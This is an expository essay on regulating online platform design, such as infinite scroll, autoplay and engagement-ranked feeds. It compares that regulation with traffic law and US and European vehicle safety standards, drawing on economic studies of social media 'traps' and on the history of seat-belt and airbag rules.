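# Design rules for online platforms: the comparison with traffic law and product safety regulation

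## What design rules are, and why they are compared with traffic law

A design rule is a legal or agreed requirement for how an online service is built or behaves, whatever its users say on it. A content rule requires a service to remove, restrict, demote or carry material because of its content. Since about 2018, some computer scientists, former platform employees and campaigners have urged governments to rely more on design rules. They often cite the history of the car, pointing out that driving became safer once governments set common rules for vehicles, roads and drivers. They want similar rules for platforms, which are online services that carry users' posts and control how other people see them, such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

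Older websites stopped at the bottom of the page, and readers had to click for more. An app with infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the last one, so the feed has no natural stopping place. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the posts each user sees. Many of these systems rank posts by the engagement they are likely to produce, meaning measured user activity such as viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Companies refine both the scrolling and the ranking through A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a changed version of the service and compare them with the rest. If the changed version keeps people on the service longer, the company may adopt it for everyone. Engineers can do this without reading any posts, but they must choose what the software should maximise. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) treats that choice as unavoidably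 a judgement about what a platform is for.

### Three ways to govern a feed

A design rule can require companies to offer a control but leave users to decide whether to use it. TikTok already offers optional screen-time tools and parental controls. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission doubted that they work, because users can easily dismiss the time tools and the parental controls demand time and skill from parents. Yet the Commission kept much of this approach in its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, published in November 2026. Article 17 names uninterrupted scrolling among the features that can encourage compulsive use, and for the most part requires companies to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly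 for fear of disrupting business models and the consumer experience, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) by Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and expects a repeat of cookie banners. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on the text, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

A government could instead order platforms to remove certain posts from the feed. Such a content rule suits material that is illegal in itself, but it does little about harm that builds up from many lawful posts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes such a case in *To Protect Kids Online, Don't Ban Them from Social Media*: a platform shows a teenager one post after another that reinforces a negative body image, and anxiety or depression follows. A moderator who looked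 at any one of those posts might find nothing to remove.

The remaining option is a rule for the feed itself, which might require stopping points or forbid automatic loading at night. The Commission also took this approach in its preliminary finding on TikTok. It considers that the company needs to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. It made a similar preliminary finding on Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, which Law360 covered in *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. The proposed EU KIDS Act of September 2026 would restrict infinite scrolling on services that minors use. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the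 term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

A design rule of this kind would treat a feed of cooking videos and a feed of campaign speeches alike, which is much of its appeal. Critics doubt that design can be separated from content in this way. Bambauer (2025), in *Is Internet Content Too Engaging?*, argues that lawmakers target design in the hope of avoiding constitutional limits on regulating speech, and objects to this.

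### The argument for common rules

Put together from several authors, the case for design rules runs like this:

1. The technology harms people who did not choose it.
2. Single users and single firms cannot fix this by themselves.
3. Policing posts one by one is ineffective, or dangerous to free speech.
4. Common rules made other dangerous technologies safer.
5. Platforms should therefore have common rules too.

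The comparison with cars comes in at the fourth step, and not everyone who made it was writing about feeds. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, used it in an argument about ethics courses. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had collected the personal data of millions of Facebook users without their consent and used it for political purposes, and universities and companies hurried to teach programmers ethics. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* (2019), Vardi responded that cars had killed many people since the Ford Model T was launched in 1908, but that the fatality rate had fallen for a century without ethics training for drivers playing any part. He credited safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws. A longer version in The Conversation adds compulsory accident insurance.

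Vardi was mainly concerned with advertising built on personal data. He thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give up a profitable, legal business. The rules he suggested as a start were modest, and none applied to feeds. They covered software terms in plain language, quick disclosure of data breaches, and independent audits of automated systems that make judicial decisions. His list of what made driving safer mixes such different measures that a legislator could not tell from it which ones to copy. He supplied only the general claim that public policy does more than moral instruction, and he later qualified it. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2024), he still wants laws and regulation, but now believes that computing also has an ethics crisis and that people who work for large technology companies should ask whether their employer serves the public good.

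The writer Andrew Keen compared the internet with cars a year before Vardi's first column. *A safety belt for the Internet* (2018) invoked Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked car makers for selling dangerous vehicles. Keen saw the modern danger in what the psychologist Adam Alter calls "hooks", the pull that apps and platforms exert on their users. He credited the seat belt's success to a mixture of regulation, better design, consumer activism and education, and wanted the same mixture for the internet. His programme goes well beyond design, to antitrust action and data protection law. It also covers content, since he wanted American law to treat platforms as media companies accountable for illegal material that their users post. He also expected individuals to do a good deal to protect themselves, writing that "No new law or product will completely protect us."

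Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, came closer to a pure design argument in *We Need Product Safety Regulations for Social Media*, an essay for Scientific American in late 2023. After the Hamas attacks on Israel that October, graphic images of the killings spread on X, and some received millions of views. Others blamed moderation, but X's policies already prohibited violent terrorist imagery, so Edelson considered it a failure of product design. People expect cars to have working brakes and medicines to be free of contamination. In her view, a feed that recommends posts faster than the company's safety systems can remove them is unsafe in the same way as a product that fails those expectations.

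Edelson's example does not fit her principle neatly, because X had laid off nearly all its trust and safety staff, and rehiring them would be a remedy through moderation. She also grants that nobody yet has all the answers on what the standards should be. She therefore asked Congress to begin with the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would make platforms disclose more about how their products work, so that researchers could start to work out the answers.

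Ravi Iyer makes the fullest case against relying on moderation, which he calls a "dead end". He is a psychologist and data scientist who spent more than four years at Meta, finishing on the team that ran Facebook's core news feed. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Design Code for Big Tech*, he used the journalist Maria Ressa's comparison of moderation to scooping a glass of water out of a dirty stream, cleaning it and pouring it back. Iyer said that cleaning the water in the glass is worth doing but leaves the stream dirty.

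Iyer set out his reasons in Time that same autumn, using the war in Gaza as his example. Many of the most inflammatory wartime posts make general claims, such as that the other side is using phosphorus bombs indiscriminately. Fact-checkers can't disprove these the way they can refute a false report about one named church, because they would have to prove that something has never happened anywhere. Some of the general claims may also be true and document abuses that the world needs to know about. Partisans on every side want to spread them, and readers want news before anyone has had time to check it. Stricter enforcement also causes errors, and Iyer notes that earlier crackdowns on posts about the same conflict led to credible reports of censorship and bias.

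From this Iyer concludes that moderation will never reach more than a small fraction of harmful content. He offers no measurement of that fraction, relying instead on his own experience and an internal Facebook document that describes whole classes of harmful posts, including personal stories and leading questions, as often unenforceable. The technology blogger Mike Masnick, whom the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure quotes, also holds that moderation at scale is "impossible to do well". Iyer would rather limit how much any one account can post and stop rewarding posts for the engagement they attract. He helped write these measures into a design code at the University of Southern California's Neely Center.

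The argument starts with the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the choice. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, holds that platforms push such costs onto society, and that even a perfectly competitive market would produce too much conspiracy theory and too little reliable knowledge. Iyer compares platforms with builders to explain why no company acts alone. Maximising children's engagement, he argues, is like building with cheap, flammable materials. The firm that does it undercuts the others, and a building code ends the race to the bottom. He believes that many executives would privately be glad to stop if their rivals did too, though he is guessing at what they think.

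Someone can accept all of this and still prefer other remedies to design rules. Balkin warns against rushing to regulate moderation directly, and would instead change companies' incentives through competition law, privacy law and the terms on which the law shields platforms from liability. *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026) proposes to charge companies for the harm, roughly as a government might tax pollution. Each company could then decide for itself what to change. Supporters of design rules therefore also need to give a reason to think that specifying how a feed should work will do better than charging companies for the harm it causes.

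### Traffic law and product safety law

The comparison with cars combines two bodies of law. Traffic law governs how people use a shared system. It sets rules on speed, right of way and drinking for millions of drivers, largely to protect them from one another. These rules apply wherever drivers are going, so the speed limit is the same on the way to a protest as on the way to work. Product safety law governs what manufacturers may sell. It binds companies, which are far fewer than drivers, and it applies before the customer has done anything. Vardi's list draws on both bodies of law. Keen's seat belt belongs to both because manufacturers have to fit it and, in most countries, drivers have to wear it.

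Posting, replying, sharing and messaging on a platform resemble traffic because people do them in a shared space, and a few accounts that flood it or gang up on someone make it worse for everyone else. Iyer's cap on how much one account can post works like a speed limit. A minimum age works like a driving age. Xinhua reported in *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) that the KIDS Act would let minors open their own accounts only from age 15.

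Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and default settings are more like the parts of a product. The company installs them, users can remove them only if the company allows it, and they affect even people who have no followers and never post. The KIDS Act takes its approach to these features from product law. Providers of very large platforms would have to demonstrate that their services are safe for children, and submit compliance plans for independent audit before introducing the relevant services or features. In *Age bans will not fix social media's harms*, former Meta executive Stonelake (2026) points out that the EU already requires most products entering its market to be safe, and sees no reason to exempt social media.

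The recommender system fits neither traffic law nor product safety regulation well. A company builds it like a component, but it then directs the flow between users much as a junction does, and its output depends on what millions of people posted and clicked that day. Howell (2026), in *Regulating Social Media Safety*, objects to the product comparison for similar reasons, because design, operation and harm are not connected on a platform the way they are in a toy. Howell calls the platform problem complex and the toy problem merely complicated. Responsibilities are also divided differently. A public authority builds the road, a manufacturer builds the car and the police stop the speeding driver, whereas a platform company does all three jobs. Even a speed limit for users would therefore normally be an order to the company.

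Traffic law and product safety law also protect different people. A speeding driver endangers pedestrians who had no say in the matter, whereas much of the harm that supporters of design rules describe falls on the platform's own users. EPIC names compulsive use as the main human harm, and the European Commission's case against TikTok centres on users' loss of self-control. Although those users chose to open the app, product safety law is still a useful model, because it protects buyers from dangers in goods they chose but could not see or guard against. Traffic law is the better guide where the victim is the target of a harassment campaign, or an electorate that includes people who have never had an account. A ban on infinite scroll and a cap on posting therefore need different justifications, and proof that the feed keeps teenagers awake does not support the cap.

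## Whether individual choice and competition can remove the harm

Most products get better without a law that tells companies how to build them, because customers leave bad products for better ones. If that worked for feeds, nobody would need a common rule, but it might not work, for three reasons.

The harm can fall on other people, which makes it an externality. Someone who joins a harassment campaign doesn't suffer the harm, and neither does the company that sells advertising beside it, so neither has much reason to stop. Users may also want to stop scrolling but fail to, and economists call the resulting harm to their later selves an internality. Finally, leaving a platform may put a user at a disadvantage only because everyone else stays. A student who quits Instagram alone stops hearing about parties, which wouldn't happen if the whole year group quit together.

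### Why users stay

Students at a college can all stay on an app even if they would be better off leaving together, because anyone who left alone would be worse off. In a simple game with invented payoffs, each student gets 1 if everybody stays, −3 if only they leave, and 4 if everybody leaves.

| | Everyone else stays | Everyone else leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Student stays | 1 | ? |
| Student leaves | −3 | 4 |

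A student who leaves while the others stay drops from 1 to −3. So they all stay, though each would rather have 4. Better information or more self-control wouldn't lead them to leave, because they are neither misinformed nor weak-willed.

To value the app, an economist would normally ask a student how much they would have to be paid to give it up while the others keep it. If the payoffs are in dollars, the answer is $4, the gap between 1 and −3, and the app looks valuable. Yet the same student would pay up to $3 to have it closed for everyone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students both kinds of question in the summer of 2023.

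TikTok users wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform, and Instagram users wanted $47. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. TikTok users would have paid $24 on average for this, and Instagram users $6. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 to have the others' accounts deactivated. The researchers included map apps as a check, and the average value of these stayed positive under both questions. Students had a reason to answer honestly, because a computer would draw the actual offer, and anyone who had overstated their price risked missing a payment they would have accepted.

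The result for TikTok is stronger than the one for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, against 46% of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving. But when the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer a world without the app, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with only 33% of TikTok users. This may be partly because the dollar values were for a month's break, while the question was about the app disappearing permanently. Even so, the dollar figures are better evidence that a trap exists than of how severe it is.

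The samples were also small, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and many people had dropped out before the pricing questions. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The researchers never shut down accounts across a campus. They had promised to do so only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never came close enough to try. Instagram respondents had put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment yet. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, as they disclose in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

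The question mark in the table stands for what a student gets by staying on after everyone else has gone, and its value matters for policy. If it is 0, an agreement to leave would hold, because nobody would want to go back. If it is 5, everyone would be tempted to break the agreement, and someone would have to enforce it. The experiment suggests the higher number. TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave, and Instagram users $37, when the researchers had supposedly asked all the other participating students to leave as well. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that coordination alone might not end the trap. But the students would still have had friends elsewhere who were on the platform, so their answers don't show how people would behave if it had really emptied.

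Some parents are trying to coordinate anyway. In the American "Wait Until 8th" pledge, families promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only once ten families in the child's grade have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. It probably helps that other parents can see whether a child has a phone, whereas they can't see a student reopening an app at night. The UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) offers some support for acting together, because in its pilots with 13- to 17-year-olds, restrictions seemed more likely to have a lasting effect when families and schools presented them as a shared norm. The government calls the research exploratory.

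### Users who want to stop and do not

Lack of self-control is a separate problem, and a person could have it with an app that none of their friends use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured this problem in 2020 among about 2,000 American adults, who installed software that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less weakened the habit, so they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

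Other participants got an optional tool that let them set daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not override on the spot. 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. People who would pay to have their own phone block them probably expect to overuse it otherwise.

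The study's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, comes from a model. The experiment showed a drop of 22 minutes. The researchers reached 48 by adding the effect of habit, because less scrolling today reduces the desire to scroll tomorrow, and so on until use settles at a lower level. The estimate therefore depends on their assumptions about how habits fade. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and they set their limits with step-by-step guidance from the surveys, which probably made the tool more effective. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

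Individual users also differ widely from the average. In a later brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They put the resulting loss at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. People can therefore overuse a platform and still value having it. But such valuations usually assume that everyone else's use stays the same, an assumption that Bursztyn and colleagues dropped.

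Cutting down on social media may not make people feel better. A 2018 study found less loneliness among young adults who limited their use, but Bradley and colleagues failed to reproduce its benefits in four new studies, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The first three of the new studies recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026). These results don't undermine the finding that people want to use the apps less, but they are a reason not to assume that doing so always improves their lives.

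### Why companies keep the feature

Companies can face a game much like the students'. Suppose two video apps both use autoplay and earn 5 each. If only one drops autoplay, some of its users switch to the other, so it earns 2 and its rival earns 8. If both drop it, they earn 6 each, perhaps because they face fewer complaints and lawsuits.

| First company, second company | Second keeps autoplay | Second drops autoplay |
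|---|---|---|
| First keeps autoplay | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| First drops autoplay | 2, 8 | 6, 6 |

Each company does better by keeping autoplay, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 2 if the other keeps autoplay, and 8 rather than 6 if the other drops it. A rule requiring both to drop it would move each company from 5 to 6. This example illustrates Iyer's building code analogy, and it would explain why executives might privately welcome such a rule.

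This argument depends heavily on the assumption that each company would earn 6 if neither used autoplay. Autoplay may also increase the total time people spend watching, in which case both companies would lose advertising income without it. If each would earn only 4, they are not in a trap, and a legislator should expect them to oppose the rule. The rule might still be a good one, but only because it prevents harm to users or others.

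Between 2019 and 2021, Instagram tested hiding "like" counts, with the stated aim of making the app less of a competition. Users felt less lonely and had fewer negative feelings, yet Instagram made the change optional instead of the default. Donaldson (2026) describes the test in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, an account of *Bad Networks*, an economic model by Akerlof, Holden and Thornton. In the model, a platform can gain by intensifying the contest for likes and followers, because more people then feel they have to join. A company with no rivals would also have this incentive, so the incentive does not depend on competition between platforms.

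### The case for leaving it to users and parents

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argues that regulators usually focus on the wrong party. Its essay, *A Law & Economics Approach to Social-Media Regulation*, bases this view on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase and uses his example of a confectioner whose noisy machines disturb the doctor next door. The doctor could pay for quieter machines, or the confectioner could pay for soundproof walls. If bargaining costs nothing, they will find the cheapest solution regardless of who has the legal right. When bargaining is too costly, the law should put the burden on whichever side can avoid the harm more cheaply.

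The Center thinks the user, or a child's parents, can usually prevent harm on social media more easily than the company can. They can set controls in the app, on the phone or on the home router, and adjust them to a particular child. A platform has to keep users, advertisers and video creators happy, so a rule that favours one group can hurt the others. A company that fears liability may also delete lawful posts or shut minors out. The Center's best evidence is that after a settlement over children's privacy limited targeted advertising on children's YouTube videos, creators of such videos made 13% less content and views of their channels fell by 22%. The Center accepts that the company may sometimes be better placed to prevent harm, for instance when it hosts anonymous users whom nobody can trace.

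The YouTube figures are reasonable evidence that rules have costs, and a limit on autoplay would also reduce advertising income. But nobody can estimate that loss from a privacy settlement. The strength of the rest of the argument depends on the harm in question.

The case for relying on individual choice holds up rather well for self-control problems, at least among adults. Many of Allcott and colleagues' participants had little to gain from any restriction, and those who did could choose their own. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (2026) describes a trial in which a self-help app cut use of people's most troublesome app by about 29 minutes a day, although it did not significantly reduce the researchers' measure of problematic social media use. Yet many of the tools people already have are weak. Allcott and colleagues point out that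 Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly let users override them immediately. A badly chosen limit may even backfire. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring* describes experiments in which low limits reduced the time people spent, while high ones could increase it.

The argument fails for the trap. A parent can block an app in a minute, but the child is then the only one who has left, at −3. A family that avoids the harm alone loses much more than it would if the whole class left together. The target of a harassment campaign also has no setting that changes what other people's feeds recommend.

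The same principle can also lead to the opposite answer. *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco*, written by a plaintiff's lawyer and published in The Argument, argues that the company behind an AI system can limit the system's harms most cheaply, and that people should be able to sue platforms over recommender systems that maximise viewing time.

### Whether more competition would help

Competition works when unhappy customers can go elsewhere. A user who switches platforms alone leaves their contacts behind, so a better rival may never get started. Interoperability is meant to fix this by letting people on different services exchange posts and messages, much as customers of different phone companies can call each other. In the student game, it would raise the payoff for leaving alone, which is −3. If a student who moved to a calmer service could still follow their friends and the payoff rose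 to 2, they would be better off leaving than staying for a payoff of 1.

American lawmakers have tried several times to require interoperability. The latest attempt, the ACCESS Act, went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that earlier bipartisan versions failed. Companies have their own reasons to restrict interoperability. Meta limited connections with the video app Vine, and X did the same with Instagram and LinkedIn.

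With third-party feeds, users stay on the platform, but someone else's software chooses and orders what they see. Mastodon, a non-profit network, already lets users adjust how it recommends posts. Third-party feeds could suit people who know they want a calmer feed and can pick one in advance. They would do less for people who never change a setting, and nothing for people harmed by what others choose to see. Interoperability has a similar gap, since false rumours would travel between connected services as easily as any other message.

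O'Grady and Scott Morton (2025), in *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs*, explain why companies may not offer safer products even where users would value them. If Coca-Cola stopped testing its drinks, people would switch to Pepsi, but users of a dominant platform have no comparable alternative. They also can't judge what they are missing, because they can't try the same service with fewer advertisements or a different feed and compare the effect on their mental health. Safety costs money, so a company that would lose few users by skimping on it will do so. Car makers once said that customers wouldn't pay for seat belts, and O'Grady and Scott Morton expect platforms to keep making the same excuse until a regulator sets minimum standards.

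Their explanation fits some kinds of safety better than others. They are thinking mostly of the cost of staff, such as moderators and fact-checkers, which grows with the service. A stopping point in a feed costs almost nothing to build. Companies avoid it because they would lose viewing time, and competition might make them more reluctant. *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* raises this objection, arguing that competition is strong, since Meta lost its dominance to TikTok, but that the companies compete to hold attention. Both accounts can be partly true. Competition would push companies to improve what users can see and compare, but it could worsen any feature that works by keeping people from leaving.

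### Which remedy fits which failure

A tax, the obvious remedy for an externality, does little against the trap. Suppose the government charges each student 1 for staying. Staying now yields 0, which is still better than the −3 from leaving, so everyone stays and is poorer. No student leaves until the charge exceeds 4. Donaldson reports that Akerlof, Holden and Thornton reach a similar conclusion in their model. Because one user hardly changes the size of a network, a tax equal to the harm each user does may not end a bad network. Ending it could take a far higher tax or a ban.

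Governments could tax the companies instead. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, favour a tax modelled on existing taxes on unhealthy goods. Officials would not have to decide which feature is at fault, and the tax might push companies towards subscriptions. It is less likely to change the feed of a company that keeps selling advertising. If every version of a feed costs about the same to run, a flat tax takes the same share from each, and the version that holds people longest still earns the most. Tech Policy Press' *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification* proposes a narrower tax on harmful amplification. This would target the behaviour itself, but somebody would have to identify which amplification is harmful, and might end up judging posts after all.

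Disclosure helps where people would act differently if they knew more, and where researchers need data to find out what a feature does. It can't help the students in the game, who already have all the relevant information. Competition law is the right tool when a company blocks a rival or cuts off connections between services, but it gives no one a reason to take the harm to outsiders into account.

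Design rules have the clearest role where one person's use harms others. A control that users can switch off doesn't protect those other people, because they don't decide whether it stays on. For the trap, the most direct rule would reduce what people lose by staying off the platform. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. Bursztyn and colleagues want regulators to look at features whose main effect is to make life worse for non-users. Letting non-users see those comments and threads would raise their −3 without banning anything that users enjoy.

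Self-control problems call for a lighter design rule. Governments could require platforms to set limits by default, or to prompt users regularly to set one, and let users turn them off. The 22% with almost no self-control problem would lose little. Banning a feature outright would require distinguishing addictive features from merely enjoyable ones, and viewing time alone can't do this because both kinds increase it. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether people would want the feature if they could decide before they are tempted. They also call for more research on this distinction, which courts and legislators already have to draw.

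## How traffic law and vehicle standards work, and what they achieved

The measures that Vardi credited with making driving safer serve different purposes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The US federal government has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, so researchers there have been able to check what many of these measures achieved.

### The layers of the system

Drivers follow some traffic rules with almost no enforcement. They keep to the right because everyone else does, and anyone who didn't would soon crash. Limits on speed and alcohol are harder to enforce, because drivers can gain by breaking them and usually still get home safely. Enforcing these limits requires police, penalties and a threshold that an officer can measure, such as a blood alcohol level. The share of US road deaths that involved alcohol-impaired driving fell from more than 40% in 1984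 to 31% in 2012, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a statistical review for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates cars.

Licensing lets the state test new drivers and ban dangerous ones. American states issue their own licences, so a driver who lost a licence in one state could apply for one in another. Congress set up a national register of withdrawn licences in 1960 and expanded it in 1966. Licensing also sets a minimum driving age, which matters because young drivers crash more. Kahane lists the ageing of the baby boomers among the reasons the death rate fell in the decade before 1975, by which time they were leaving their most dangerous driving years.

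Road engineers can prevent a crash or make it less severe without relying on the driver. A barrier between carriageways stops a head-on collision even if the driver has fallen asleep. States run most road safety programmes, and NHTSA writes uniform standards for them and helps fund them under the Highway Safety Act of 1966.

Compulsory insurance helps victims get compensation when the driver at fault has no money. It also gives insurers a financial interest in how cars are built, because they pay for the injuries. American insurers fund their own crash tests, and in the 1980s some sued the government for dropping a safety rule.

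Finally, crash investigators supply the facts the other layers depend on. The federal census covers only fatal crashes, but a second programme has examined a sample of crashes in detail since 1979. Linking crashes to the equipment in each car allowed NHTSA to publish 82 evaluations of individual standards and devices between 1975 and Kahane's review.

### Why attention moved from drivers to cars

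The best way to prevent an injury in a crash is sometimes to change something other than what caused the crash. For decades, safety campaigns treated crashes as driver mistakes, and they were largely right about the cause. A federal survey in 2008 attributed about 95% of crashes to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4% to vehicle failure. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal road safety agency in 1966, used a table, now known as the Haddon matrix, to make the case for looking beyond the cause. The entries below are typical examples.

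| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Sobriety, eyesight, training | Brakes, tyres, lights | Speed limits, street lighting |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Airbag, steering column that gives way | Guardrails, poles that break off |
| After the crash | General health | Fuel tank that doesn't leak | Ambulances, trauma centres |

Campaigns for careful driving address only the top left cell. A drunk driver who hits a tree may still live if the steering column collapses instead of crushing his chest, and the column works equally well for a sober driver who swerved to avoid a child. Kahane estimates that these columns reduce driver deaths in frontal crashes by 12.1%. The manufacturer fits the column once, without having to persuade millions of drivers every year as a campaign does.

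The matrix is a checklist, and it doesn't show which cell offers the most safety for the money. Working that out takes evidence on each measure, and little existed for cars in 1966.

### The Act of 1966

Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* the year after Nader's book came out. The Senate passed its initial version 76 to 0 and the House passed its own 371 to 0, according to the University of Delaware Library.

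The Act allows the government to set minimum standards for vehicle performance, and each standard must meet three requirements. It must be practicable, taking into account whether manufacturers have the technology and what it costs. It must meet a need for safety, which Congress defined as protecting the public against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. And it must be stated in objective terms, so manufacturers can know in advance whether a car will comply.

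A performance standard sets the result a vehicle must achieve in a defined test and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. Saylor's 2022 law review comment, *The Road to Transportation Justice*, sketches one for protecting pedestrians. When a car hits a dummy at a given speed, the force on the dummy's head must stay below a given limit. Engineers can meet the limit with a softer bonnet, a different shape or anything else that works.

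American car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet every safety standard and attach a permanent label saying so, without needing government approval before sale. Federal officers may then test cars, enter factories and demand records. If a car fails to meet a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners, and since 1974 it has also had to repair the car free of charge. The original fines were modest, at up to $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series of violations.

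States may not set a different standard for the same aspect of performance, so manufacturers deal with one national rule. But a company that meets the federal standard can still lose in court, because Congress wrote that compliance does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Supreme Court narrowed that liability in 2000 in *Geier v. American Honda*, when it blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag, reasoning that federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of devices.

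### One standard, from the seat belt to the airbag

That choice resulted from a long fight over Standard 208, which covers how vehicles protect occupants in a crash. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion on the dispute, White (1983) counted about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the standard's main requirement.

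The first version of the standard, in 1967, required seat belts in all cars. Because too few people wore them, the government proposed "passive" protection in 1969, which works without any action by the occupant. This could be an airbag or a belt attached to the door that wrapped around the passenger automatically. By 1972 the government had decided to require full passive protection in front seats from August 1975. Until then, manufacturers could instead fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

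Chrysler went to court. The judges accepted the idea of passive protection but found that the crash test was not objective enough, because the government had not specified the test dummy in detail. The decision left the interlock available as an option, and most manufacturers chose it for their 1974 models. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst's history of the agency, reports that motorists bombarded Congress with complaints about it. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned the government from requiring them or any warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

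The passive requirement then changed with each transport secretary. William Coleman suspended it in 1976 because he expected public resistance, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Brock Adams reinstated it in 1977, when NHTSA estimated that passive devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The agency dropped it in 1981 under Andrew Lewis.

In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to comply with the rule in the cheapest way, by putting automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Most of these belts would be a type that owners could detach and leave off for good, so they might not protect anybody. NHTSA had not changed its mind about airbags, but it no longer expected the rule to bring much benefit for its cost of about $1 billion.

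State Farm, an insurer, challenged the decision and won. All nine justices agreed that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. If detachable belts didn't work, it could have stopped accepting them and kept the rest of the rule. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly, since a person who reattached one would be protected on every later trip without doing anything more. The Court required an agency that abandons a safety rule to explain why, using the evidence it has, but it did not order the government to require airbags.

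In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole reissued Standard 208, which again required passive protection in front seats, through either automatic belts or airbags. She promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts, which gave manufacturers a reason to campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, though not enough to cancel the rule, and in 1991 Congress ordered airbags for all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade.

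The belt laws mattered more than the devices at the centre of the fight. Kahane estimates that vehicle technologies saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, and that the increase came mainly from people starting to use belts their cars already had. In 2012 seat belts saved about 15,500 lives and frontal airbags about 2,900. Belts were a safety feature that users had to activate themselves, and they did much less than they could until laws required people to use them.

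### Approval before sale in Europe

European governments check a vehicle's design before it goes on sale. A manufacturer submits each new type of vehicle to a national authority, a designated laboratory tests samples, and approval in one EU country allows sale throughout the EU. The manufacturer must then ensure that every car it builds matches the approved type. The pre-launch audits in the proposed EU KIDS Act are closer to this model than to the American one.

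Checking designs before sale can stop a dangerous one before it hurts anyone, but it takes time and is only as reliable as the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the emissions checks that both Europe and the United States require before sale, because their software detected the test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Independent measurements on the road showed that the cars polluted more in normal driving. After the scandal broke in 2015, the EU required national authorities to test more cars already on the market. Prior approval and later checks therefore complement each other, particularly for products whose behaviour depends on software.

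### How far deaths fell

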